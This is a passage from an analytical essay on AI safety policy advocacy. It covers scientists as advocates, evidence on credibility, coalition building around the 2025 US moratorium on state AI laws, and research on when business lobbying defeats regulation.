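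Segerie partly agrees with Ngo, but blames raising the alarm without making demands. He thinks campaigners can now make many concrete demands, including enforcement of the EU's code of practice and of the new state laws. On that view, Ngo's objection is a reason to write proposals before raising the alarm. A proposal gives worried listeners something to support, though it can't stop ambitious ones from starting companies.

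*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to Ngo, disputes his claim by arguing that critics tend to compare campaigners with an imaginary group that makes no mistakes. It says critics should instead ask who would have taken the campaigners' place, which for AI would have been a community of optimistic futurists who would hardly have noticed the risks. Ngo conceded in the comments that people could use his concept to demoralise anyone who attempts something difficult, but he still thinks the pattern is real. Neither side can show what would have happened without the early warnings.

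Researchers can't avoid this risk by staying out of politics. Ngo suspects that many of the dangerous-capability tests that safety researchers designed for prevention will instead help companies develop those capabilities faster. A reader replying in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* accepted that public advocacy has risks, but argued that Ngo's case would be just as strong if the hopeful and gloomy scenarios were swapped.

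### Four roles for a scientist

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles that scientists can play in politics. Suppose a researcher finds that a model can break into a power station's control software. A pure scientist publishes the result and leaves its use to others. A science arbiter answers factual questions from legislators, such as how reliable the test is. An issue advocate urges legislators to fine any developer that skips the test. An honest broker sets out several options, perhaps fines, licences and liability, with the likely effects of each, and lets the legislators choose.

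Pielke regards all four roles as legitimate. He argues that facts can settle a question when people share a goal and the evidence is firm. When people disagree about values and the evidence is uncertain, scientists who offer only facts tend to end up being used to support one side. He criticises "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists claim to present only the science while promoting a particular policy.

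Green-Lowe asks researchers to be issue advocates. He tells people who write policy papers to stop listing the pros and cons of several proposals, as an honest broker would, and instead to identify the best one and defend it. The reader who sorted his eleven policies wanted more comparison of the options before anyone started drafting. They disagree mainly about whether researchers already understand the options well enough to choose. Researchers probably do understand a duty to report accidents well enough, but the case for more comparison is stronger for compulsory insurance, since CAIP itself could not say how much cover to require.

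A researcher can advocate for policies in one role and refrain from doing so in another. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, and he also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarises evidence for governments and makes no policy recommendations. The campaigner Connor Leahy criticised an update to that report in October 2025, saying it did not discuss superintelligence or loss of control. Professional bodies could also do some of the work. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes such a role for one of the field's main conferences, which would leave individual members free to campaign.

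Segerie takes seriously the worry that known advocates lose their place in technical forums. He writes that CeSIA gets invitations partly because it looks like a neutral expert body, and that international institutions are less open to pure campaign groups. He describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for AI "red lines". The final text named no specific risk because its drafters feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. But CeSIA had itself removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which Segerie now regrets.

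He replies that a mature field divides the work, with some organisations pressing from outside while others advise from within. He also thinks that speaking frankly does researchers less harm than it used to, now that more people have made public statements about the risks. Bengio worked on the EU's code after he backed SB 1047, which fits this view, and Segerie's own career fits it too. OECD's *Charbel-Raphael Segerie*, a profile page, lists him as an observer in its network of AI experts and as a contributor to the same code. These examples can't settle the matter, because there would be no record of a researcher whom officials quietly stopped inviting.

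### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

There is better evidence about the general public. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested how Americans react to a climate scientist who takes a position. Participants read a short biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The researchers varied the post, from a plain report of a finding to a call for a specific policy, and asked how credible he seemed. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by a member of the team, describes the experiment.

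According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, Wilson lost credibility with the 1,235 participants in only one of the six versions, when he recommended building nuclear power plants. He kept it when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, although the coal industry was fighting such limits at the time. A scientist can therefore support a proposal that faces commercial opposition without losing credibility.

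The experiment could have missed small effects. Its 1,235 participants were split among six versions, so each group had at most about 206 people, and comparing two groups of that size will often miss a difference smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants also saw only one post, whereas a real advocate repeats the message for years. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the results, welcomed them but warned colleagues not to treat them as a "green light".

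Endorsing a candidate has a clearer downside. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, ran an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans and told a randomly chosen group about the endorsement. The news greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and led them to request far fewer of its articles on how well vaccines work. It also lowered their trust in scientists in general. Biden supporters' trust in the journal hardly rose, and there was little sign that the news changed anyone's mind about either candidate.

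Later online experiments suggest that milder partisanship also reduces credibility. About 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists rated profiles of invented academics whose social media posts leaned left, right or neither way. They found the neutral academics most credible, and credibility fell steadily as the posts became more political in either direction. People were also less willing to read the political academics' work, especially if they held opposing views. Kotcher's scientist didn't lose credibility in most versions, perhaps because he argued about policies in his own field and never mentioned a party.

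Attitudes to scientists in politics can also change. *An anchor in troubled times* compares German surveys from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share who agreed that political decisions should rest on science was 56% in September 2019, in a question about climate protests, and 81% in April 2020, in a question about the pandemic. Over the same period, more people came to think scientists should stay out of politics. Apparently many Germans wanted politicians to follow scientific advice without scientists campaigning for it.

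None of these experiments involved AI researchers, and none surveyed legislators or their staff, whose trust matters most when a researcher brings them a bill. Kotcher's climate scientist calling for carbon limits is the closest match to a researcher who backs mandatory testing of AI models. That comparison holds as long as bills have sponsors from both parties, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does. If one party adopts AI safety, people may read support for a testing bill as support for that party, and the results for *Nature* would become the better comparison.

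## What kind of proposal can a broad coalition support?

Opponents of regulation can unite around a simple demand for less of it. In June 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business groups asked Congress to suspend state and local AI rules for ten years. The signatories included the Meat Institute, the Independent Petroleum Association of America and an association of food equipment manufacturers. Because none of them was asking for an AI law, they didn't have to agree on what a good one would look like.

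Groups that want regulation have to agree on which rules to propose. A trade union may want limits on software that monitors workers, while parents want age checks on chatbots and safety researchers want tests of frontier models. Including all three in a bill gives opponents more to attack, but the union and the parents have little reason to help pass a bill that contains only the tests.

### One demand from hundreds of groups

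Members of a doctors' peace organisation launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in Australia in 2007. Very different groups could support its demand for a ban, and by 2017 the campaign had 468 partner organisations in about 100 countries. Doctors argued that no health service could cope with the wounded after a nuclear explosion. Religious groups objected to weapons that kill civilians indiscriminately, and people from former test sites wanted help for the sick and a clean-up of contaminated land.

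The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) first called for a comprehensive convention, with a timetable for disarmament and inspections to verify it. Such a treaty needed the nuclear-armed states, which had little interest in negotiating one. ICAN then switched to a simpler ban that other governments could adopt without them. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at a UN conference that the nuclear-armed states did not attend. The Netherlands voted against the treaty and Singapore abstained.

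The treaty, in force since January 2021, bars its members from making, owning, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from hosting another country's. It also requires them to help victims of nuclear use and testing on their territory. More than 70 states have joined, but most had already promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons. The new treaty also gave some investors a reason to avoid the manufacturers. The Dutch pension fund ABP announced in 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies involved in making nuclear weapons.

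None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and there is no sign that it has led any of them to dismantle a warhead. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, counted about 12,200 warheads in January 2025 and found that nearly all nine states were modernising their arsenals. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons could win a vote on the treaty because it stopped waiting for the states that would have to disarm, and those states are free to ignore the treaty. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would have the same weakness.

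### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025 a coalition in the United States defeated a moratorium on state AI laws that the Chamber of Commerce supported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed one in 2024, and House Republicans put a ten-year version into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman who voted for the bill, later admitted she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

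The bill went through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority if its provisions concern the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal grants, so that states that regulated AI would lose money. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Opponents warned that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme as well as the $500 million set aside for AI, which gave states with poor rural internet a second reason to object.

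Technology companies, their trade bodies, venture capitalists and members of the Trump administration supported the moratorium, according to the Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). They argued that conflicting state laws would slow American firms in their competition with China. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee collected opponents' statements in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* and *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

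| Opponent | Main reason |
|---|---|
| 17 Republican governors | States could no longer protect their residents from misuse of AI |
| 40 state attorneys general | Hundreds of existing and pending state laws would be affected |
| Heritage Foundation (conservative think tank) | States could not restrain large technology companies, and no federal safeguards would replace their laws |
| Institute for Family Studies | Laws against AI-generated pornography, including of children, would fall |
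| Teamsters (trade union) | Workers would suffer while a few companies got special treatment |
| National Fair Housing Alliance | Consumers would have no remedy for harm |
| American Association for Justice (trial lawyers) | People injured or defrauded by AI systems could not sue |
| Encode (AI safety and youth advocacy group) | States could not respond to deepfake pornography, fraud and emerging risks |
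| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI is changing too fast for a ten-year ban without a federal plan |

Few of these reasons concern catastrophic risk. Encode, one of the sponsors of California's frontier AI law, cited deepfakes and fraud first. Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to Congress. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says drove her 14-year-old son to suicide.

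### What Blackburn was offered

The most prominent Republican opponent in the Senate was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. On Sunday 29 June she made a deal with Cruz. Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025) describes a moratorium of five years instead of ten, with exemptions for state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. The second exemption mattered to Nashville's music industry, which had backed a Tennessee law against copying artists' voices with AI. Blackburn also hoped that Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

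The exemptions would protect a state law only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. LawAI, a legal research group, argued in an analysis published that night that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. On Monday a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) wrote to the Senate's leaders. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes the coalition's argument that laws written to deal with AI burden AI systems by design, so companies could challenge nearly all of them in court. The AFL-CIO (2025), the largest federation of American unions, called the compromise "dangerously worse than the original version".

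The same morning, Mike Davis, a conservative activist, attacked the deal on the podcast of former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people then contacted their senators 9,000 times. He also urged Trump's team to stay out of the dispute. Bannon says he promised Blackburn his audience's support if she withdrew, though her office denies that he persuaded her. IAPP's *A view from DC* attributes her reversal to the letter from the 130 organisations and to Cruz's refusal to remove the burden clause. Because all of this happened within about a day, it is hard to say what changed her mind.

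On Monday evening Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in sponsoring an amendment to delete the whole provision. Her switch gave the opponents about 50 votes, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, then joined them. The remaining Republicans waited for Trump to endorse the compromise publicly, which would have made it safer to vote for. He didn't, and at about 4 a.m. on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the provision. Cruz voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep it.

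Senators disliked the moratorium less than the margin suggests. Nguyen reports that it seemed to have enough votes on Monday morning, and most Republicans abandoned it only when it was about to lose.

AI safety groups deserve some of the credit, since they helped build the coalition and circulated LawAI's analysis. But Transformer calls the vote a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, because Blackburn accepted the moratorium when she thought it spared laws protecting children and artists. It speculates that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, like SB 1047, would have passed. Nobody can test that, but Blackburn's deal supports it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, complained in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that Blackburn worried about the wrong threats, though he agreed with her that Congress shouldn't stop the states from acting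 if it couldn't act itself.

Blackburn's reversal frustrated the leaders of both commerce committees and made her own bills on children and artists less likely to pass, IAPP reported. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats* that a year later she was preparing a bill that would displace state AI laws in exchange for child-safety rules, this time in a deal with the White House.

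### Is it easier to block a measure than to pass one?

Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks it is harder for the coalition to decide what it wants than to agree on what it opposes. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," she says in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*.

The moratorium's opponents would probably have split over a federal law. Republican governors defended states' right to make their own rules, so they might object to any federal safety law that displaced those rules, strict or weak. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told the Associated Press that she wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with the rest left to the states. The unions wanted protection for workers, which employers would resist even if AI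 developers didn't.

Procedure also favoured the coalition, because this time the industry was the side that needed to pass a bill. A bill needs a majority in the House and the Senate and usually the president's signature, and in the Senate most bills outside reconciliation also need 60 votes to end debate. To stop it, the coalition needed to win only one vote in one chamber. The industry's allies were also less united than the Chamber's letter suggests. Senator Todd Young saw a moratorium as a way to force Congress to write federal rules, and he apparently preferred a shorter one than Blackburn had negotiated, according to IAPP. Other supporters mainly wanted fewer rules.

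The vote therefore shows that a coalition can beat the technology industry when it defends existing laws. It is weaker evidence that a coalition can win new ones, for which the state laws in California, New York and Illinois are better precedents. ICAN united behind a new rule, but the rule was a prohibition, and most of the governments that voted for it did not have to give anything up.

### Statements that anyone can sign

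Joint statements are another way to find a shared demand. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first signatories included the leading AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, which was easy for them because the statement didn't commit them to changing anything.

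In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of the three companies did not. The new supporters included Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, as well as Prince Harry and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

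The statement attracted signatories from across the political spectrum even though it asked for a ban, but the ban did exclude the people whose companies would have to obey it. The statement is not yet a political proposal. A legislature would have to define superintelligence in terms that a regulator could apply to a model in training, and decide who judges whether scientists agree. Each decision could lose signatories. A union leader and a libertarian might both endorse the statement and then disagree about giving a federal agency the power to inspect data centres.

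### How broad should the coalition be?

Some campaigners want AI safety advocates to ally with people who worry about jobs, children and data centres. Alex McCoy works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that the movement will never match the industry's money and influence without allies that have power of their own. He says Congress will legislate on AI in some form and the organised groups that take part will shape the result, so safety concerns will be left out if their advocates stay away.

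McCoy also sees a common cause behind complaints about job losses, surveillance and the risk of losing control of AI, which is that a few companies make decisions nobody else can check. On this view, someone who starts by opposing a data centre may come to support limits on frontier models. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, says his main concern is extinction but that campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that issue.

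The policy writer Anton Leicht replies that the demands which draw crowds often make poor policy. A local ban on data centres, for example, may move them elsewhere without making any model safer. He thinks a badly run popular movement could damage AI safety's two main political assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's mild support for regulation. He also expects any bill that tries to address everyone's concerns to lose its provisions on catastrophic risk.

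Other sceptics in AI safety add that the most helpful measures, such as an international pause, are drastic. Politicians will adopt them only if they understand why superhuman AI could be dangerous, and they don't learn that from campaigns about present harms.

The moratorium fight provides evidence for both sides. Safety groups would almost certainly have lost without allies who cared about children, music and states' rights. But Blackburn's deal clearly shows the drift Leicht fears, since she was ready to give up state laws on catastrophic risk to protect the ones she cared about. A broad coalition is most reliable when opponents can't satisfy its members separately. The original moratorium united the coalition against it by threatening nearly every state AI law, and the exemptions were an attempt to split that coalition.

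Supporters of a new bill could try to copy that structure by choosing provisions that several groups need. Protection for employees who report dangers is one candidate, because it helps unions, parents and safety researchers learn what companies know. A duty to report serious incidents could work similarly if the law defined incidents broadly enough. Such provisions are harder to trade away than a list with one clause for each ally, though they tend to be milder than a limit on what companies may build.

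Alliances can also lead safety groups to support other groups' demands. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute signed a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Labour organisations led the drafting. Signing may earn the institute help later, but it doesn't oblige the unions to back a law on superintelligence.

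### Proposals that serve existing goals

Safety proposals that also serve other political goals need neither a mass movement nor politicians who care about catastrophic risk. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued for them in *Transformer*. A ministry that wants economic growth might fund AI tools for developing vaccines, which would also help against an engineered pathogen. A government worried about foreign threats might pay for experts who can test new models. Plans for handling a large cyberattack on power or water supplies are useful whatever officials think of superintelligence.

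Whittlestone insists that the second benefit be real, not a pretext for a safety measure. She also wants advocates to have stricter rules ready for when an accident or a striking new ability makes politicians more interested.

This approach has the best chance of quick adoption, partly because most of her examples cost AI companies little. Governments would learn more about dangerous models and cope better with an attack, but they would gain no power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Commercial opposition is strongest to measures that would give them that power.

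Whether a legislature will adopt a policy is a separate question from whether the policy would work. A ban on training larger models might do much to reduce risk but have almost no chance of passing, while a voluntary reporting scheme might pass easily but do little to reduce risk. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) treats the two questions separately. It describes a system that uses language models to simulate how companies, governments and other groups respond to a policy. The system predicts whether a measure will pass, which groups it will affect and whether each will gain or lose.

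The researchers compare these predictions with past policies, including 679 hand-labelled cases. They don't check the system's explanation of how a policy produces its effects, and correctly predicting that a group will gain doesn't show how much it will gain. Campaigners can't yet rely on such a simulation to choose the most effective AI safety measure that could pass, because nobody has validated it for that purpose.

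### Which arguments win support?

Surveys show widespread unease about AI. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) cites an Edelman poll from November 2025 in which 32% of Americans felt confident about AI and 17% wanted more of it in everyday life. The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults with its superintelligence statement, and 64% of them said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute had an interest in the result, and agreeing with a pollster takes less commitment than voting on the issue.

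People may accept the extinction argument without giving it much weight. A 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, covered more than 10,000 people in five countries. Transformer reports that existential risk came last among their concerns about AI in every demographic group.

An experiment in Britain measured willingness to act, which is closer to what a campaign needs. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. More than a quarter of participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

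These results favour a broad campaign if the aim is to get people to sign petitions or write to their representatives. They are weaker evidence of which law those people would support. Someone who signs because data centres use too much water may not care about tests for loss of control, and the reaction of British adults just after reading a text may not last until an election.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from other problems, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Groups that campaign on those harms therefore have less reason to fear an alliance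 with AI safety. The experiments didn't test whether a campaign about jobs or children would make people care less about catastrophe.

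## When does business opposition defeat a proposal?

A proposal that most of the public supports can still lose to a few companies. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would cost three companies $100 million each and be worth $10 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $300 million. But each company has good reason to spend millions to stop the rule, while no citizen would spend more than $10 to support it. Citizens have little reason to spend even that, because they benefit from the rule whether or not they contribute, and one person's $10 won't change the result.

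Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* points out that Olson mainly wanted to know how interest groups manage to organise at all. It also cites a typical example of the imbalance, in which a football team spent $4 million campaigning for a publicly funded stadium and its opponents raised $20,000.

Large groups can overcome the free-rider problem if a few people pay for everyone. A small number of wealthy donors provide much of the money for AI safety advocacy, so it depends less on small contributions than Olson's theory would suggest.

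### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning to different kinds of policy, most fully in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He asked whether a proposal's costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples in this table come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
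|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (higher welfare spending) |

Client politics is the easiest for business, because the people who gain from a policy lobby for it while those who lose hardly notice. Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest for reformers. It is named after the "entrepreneur", a politician or campaigner who rouses the public on behalf of people who wouldn't organise themselves, often after a scandal or a disaster.

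A law that requires tests of frontier AI models is an example of entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers would pay for the tests and everyone would be slightly safer. Exempting small developers leaves fewer companies with a reason to object, but the companies still covered have the most money. A bill's details can also give other businesses a reason to lobby for it, as an annual audit requirement does for auditing firms.

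Many of those who stood to lose from the 2025 moratorium on state AI rules, including governors, trade unions and the music industry, were already organised. That is why the moratorium did not fit the pattern of client politics, even though a federal law that only displaced state rules seems to fit it, with large gains for developers and small losses for everyone else.

A ban on autonomous weapons would also spread its benefits widely, mostly among civilians and soldiers whom the weapons might otherwise kill. The losses would fall on manufacturers and on the armed forces that want the weapons. Wilson's table fits this case less well because he was describing politics within one country. In Geneva, the governments that expect to lose help make the decision, and any one of them can block it.

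### What happened on 98 issues

Olson and Wilson explain who is likely to organise, but the better-organised side doesn't always win. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tested how often it wins in the United States. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones the highest chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each for the last issue they had dealt with. The sample therefore included obscure issues, such as payments to social workers in nursing facilities, and famous ones, such as trade with China. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed 98 issues for about four years.

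Policy had not changed on 68 of the issues after two years, and on 58 it still had not changed after four. Of the 40 issues on which it did change, 27 ended in a significant change and 13 in a modest one. Campaigns were also long. On 62 of the issues, lobbyists were active both before and after the first two years of the study.

Lobbying spending and campaign donations predicted the winner about as well as chance. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the issues where the researchers could compare the two sides, and the side that gave more to election campaigns won on 47%.

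Baumgartner and colleagues give two main reasons. First, a well-funded campaign provokes a well-funded response, so the two sides usually had similar resources. Second, rich and poor groups often work together. For example, drug companies and AIDS activists, who normally fight over prices, jointly lobbied for money to buy medicines for uninsured patients. Each company contributed $5,000 and each activist group $500 to the campaign, which succeeded.

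Money mattered more when one side had far more of it, but that was true of only 19 issues. Defenders of the existing policy with a large advantage won on six of seven issues, while challengers with a large advantage won on five of twelve. Across all the issues, the researchers estimated that defenders had a 76% chance of success over two years if their relative resources were weak and a 94% chance if they were strong. For challengers, the chances were 17% and 32%. After four years, the effect of resources was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

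The White House's position was a better predictor of the outcome. An existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving two years when the administration supported it or stayed out, and a 29% chance when the administration wanted change. Presidents may prefer fights they expect to win, so their influence may not explain all of this difference. Still, a president's opposition to a frontier AI law seems to be a greater obstacle than a rich company's.

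One of the 98 cases shows how an industry facing heavy losses can lose a political fight. At the end of the Clinton administration, the Environmental Protection Agency cut the sulphur allowed in petrol by 90%. Refiners had to buy expensive equipment, and observers expected many small refineries in the West to go bankrupt. The refiners lobbied hard against the rule but lost. Carmakers had sided with environmentalists because cleaner petrol would cut emissions more than redesigned engines would, and scientists strongly agreed on this.

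These results don't show that business has little power, because existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying and some proposals never get far enough for anybody to lobby over them. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares the study with work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of a small top tier of interest groups influence which policies governments adopt. Both findings can be true, since the total spending on each side may cancel out while a few well-established groups keep their influence.

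Some of the same researchers later compared businesses with citizen groups on the 98 issues. They reported in Good Authority that the two did equally well when they faced opposition, but businesses did better when they didn't. Businesses obtained money for army helicopters without resistance, for example, while citizen groups that wanted changes to criminal justice met no organised opposition but made little progress, because policymakers mostly ignored them. A company can easily win a technical amendment to an AI bill when nobody else reads the amendment.

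### Public attention

Business also does well on issues that few voters follow. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, examines the rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters rarely took notice of the rules, so political parties left them alone and organised managers largely decided them. Culpepper attributes the managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations.

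The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue. It differs from approval, because most people can support a rule in a poll without ever asking what their representative did about it. It is harder to tell whether voters care enough about AI to make politicians afraid of ignoring them than whether they want it regulated.

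*American Business and Political Power* (2000), by Mark Smith, supports a similar conclusion about the United States. Smith used the positions of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to identify issues on which business was united, and compared those positions with the laws Congress passed after the Second World War. He found that united business lost its legislative battles unless the public was on its side. Companies tend to unite over subjects such as taxes, air pollution and product liability, which also attract the most press coverage and the most determined opponents. The Chamber's defeat over the AI moratorium fits this pattern.

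The 98 issues provide some evidence against a simple version of the argument. Several business victories under President George W. Bush, including the repeal of the estate tax, received more press coverage than important issues that citizen groups won, according to Good Authority. This fits Culpepper's theory less well, although press coverage is only a rough measure of how much voters care. Baumgartner and colleagues also found almost no relation between an issue's salience and whether policy changed. That finding is compatible with the theory, which concerns who wins rather than how often policy changes.

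Business can also win a public argument. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper compares several Swiss referendums. Voters approved limits on executive pay despite united business opposition, but rejected an inheritance tax after business associations persuaded many of them that it would ruin small and medium-sized firms. CCIA similarly appeals to the interests of small businesses when it argues against differing state AI laws. Public attention therefore helps a proposal most when its supporters can keep the debate on the danger they want to prevent.

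According to the same article, trade associations are more divided than they used to be, and individual companies, especially the technology giants, now lobby for themselves. Governments can take advantage of these divisions. When Britain reformed its banks after the financial crisis, each large bank fought over how the new rules would affect its own structure, and the banks stopped defending their common interests.

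But large companies also have structural power, which means governments take their interests into account because the economy depends on their investment. Culpepper cites Ireland, where successive governments have had to consider the demands of the American technology firms that locate there. A state that hopes to attract new data centres might weaken an AI bill before any company asks it to.

### Why business often loses in Brussels

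European evidence shows that the success of business opposition depends heavily on who controls the agenda. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues in these proposals. For each issue, they used a scale from 0 to 100 to place each interest group's position, the final result and the outcome if no new law passed.

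A group's score was its distance from the outcome without a law, minus its distance from the final result. In a dispute over noise limits for car tyres, tyre and car manufacturers wanted no stricter limits, which put them at 0, the same point as the outcome without a law. Environmental groups were at 100, and the final rule was at 75. The manufacturers therefore scored −75 (0 minus 75), and the environmental groups scored +75 (100 minus 25).

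| | Won | Lost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen groups | 65% | 12% | 25.2 |
| Business groups | 39% | 44% | −1.8 |

The rest won or lost five points at most. Business did better when interest groups disagreed less, averaging 9.6 on issues with little conflict and −8.7 on issues with a lot. It also did far better when governments only had to consult the European Parliament than when the Parliament had an equal say.

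Dür and colleagues argue that once the European Commission proposes a law, companies that would prefer no law can usually only limit the damage, because the proposal will probably pass. The Commission gains authority by producing new regulation, and it puts forward proposals that it expects the member governments and the European Parliament to accept.

The researchers started with proposals the Commission had already made, so their results leave out any that business had persuaded it to abandon before that point. They also measured success rather than influence, and a group can get what it wants without having affected the decision. Their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, makes the more modest claim that business is no more influential than other interests.

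The American and European findings can be reconciled because defending the existing rules is a stronger position in Washington, where a proposal can fail at many points and usually does, than in Brussels, where most Commission proposals eventually become law. A frontier AI bill in Congress resembles the Washington case. The status quo has an even greater advantage in Geneva, where decisions need consensus.

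### How much did lobbying hurt the US climate bill?

None of these studies estimates how much opponents reduced a particular bill's chances of passing. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to estimate this for the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have created a national market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. The bill passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and failed in the Senate in 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

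Meng and Rode first had to establish which companies stood to gain or lose. They preferred not to rely on what the companies said, since firms have reasons to exaggerate, as Skeptical Science explains. They looked instead at how share prices moved when the bill's prospects changed, using the odds in a prediction market, where people bet on whether such a policy would become law. If the odds rose by ten percentage points and a company's shares fell by 1% relative to the market, then certain passage should have cost the company about 10% of its value. (These figures are only an illustration.)

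*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) compared each company's expected gain or loss from a climate bill with its lobbying expenses. To estimate how this spending affected the bill, the paper assumed that a rational company stops spending when another dollar of lobbying no longer improves its prospects by a dollar. Under that assumption, a company's spending indicates how much it expects lobbying to achieve. The paper concluded that companies expecting losses lobbied more effectively than those expecting gains.

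Meng and Rode estimate that the bill had a 55% chance of passing without lobbying and a 42% chance with it, a drop of nearly a quarter. They put the expected cost of that drop to society at $60 billion, which implies that they valued the bill at about $460 billion. EPIC, the university's energy policy institute, notes that those expected to gain from the bill had outspent those expected to lose.

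The method's weak point is how it infers probability from spending. Nobody can observe the chance that a single bill would have had without lobbying, so the 55% is a model estimate, and it is wrong if companies misjudged how well lobbying works. Some companies probably lobbied to change the bill, for instance to obtain free permits, rather than to pass or kill it. Because the method relies on share prices, it leaves out private companies, which would be a serious gap in a study of AI developers.

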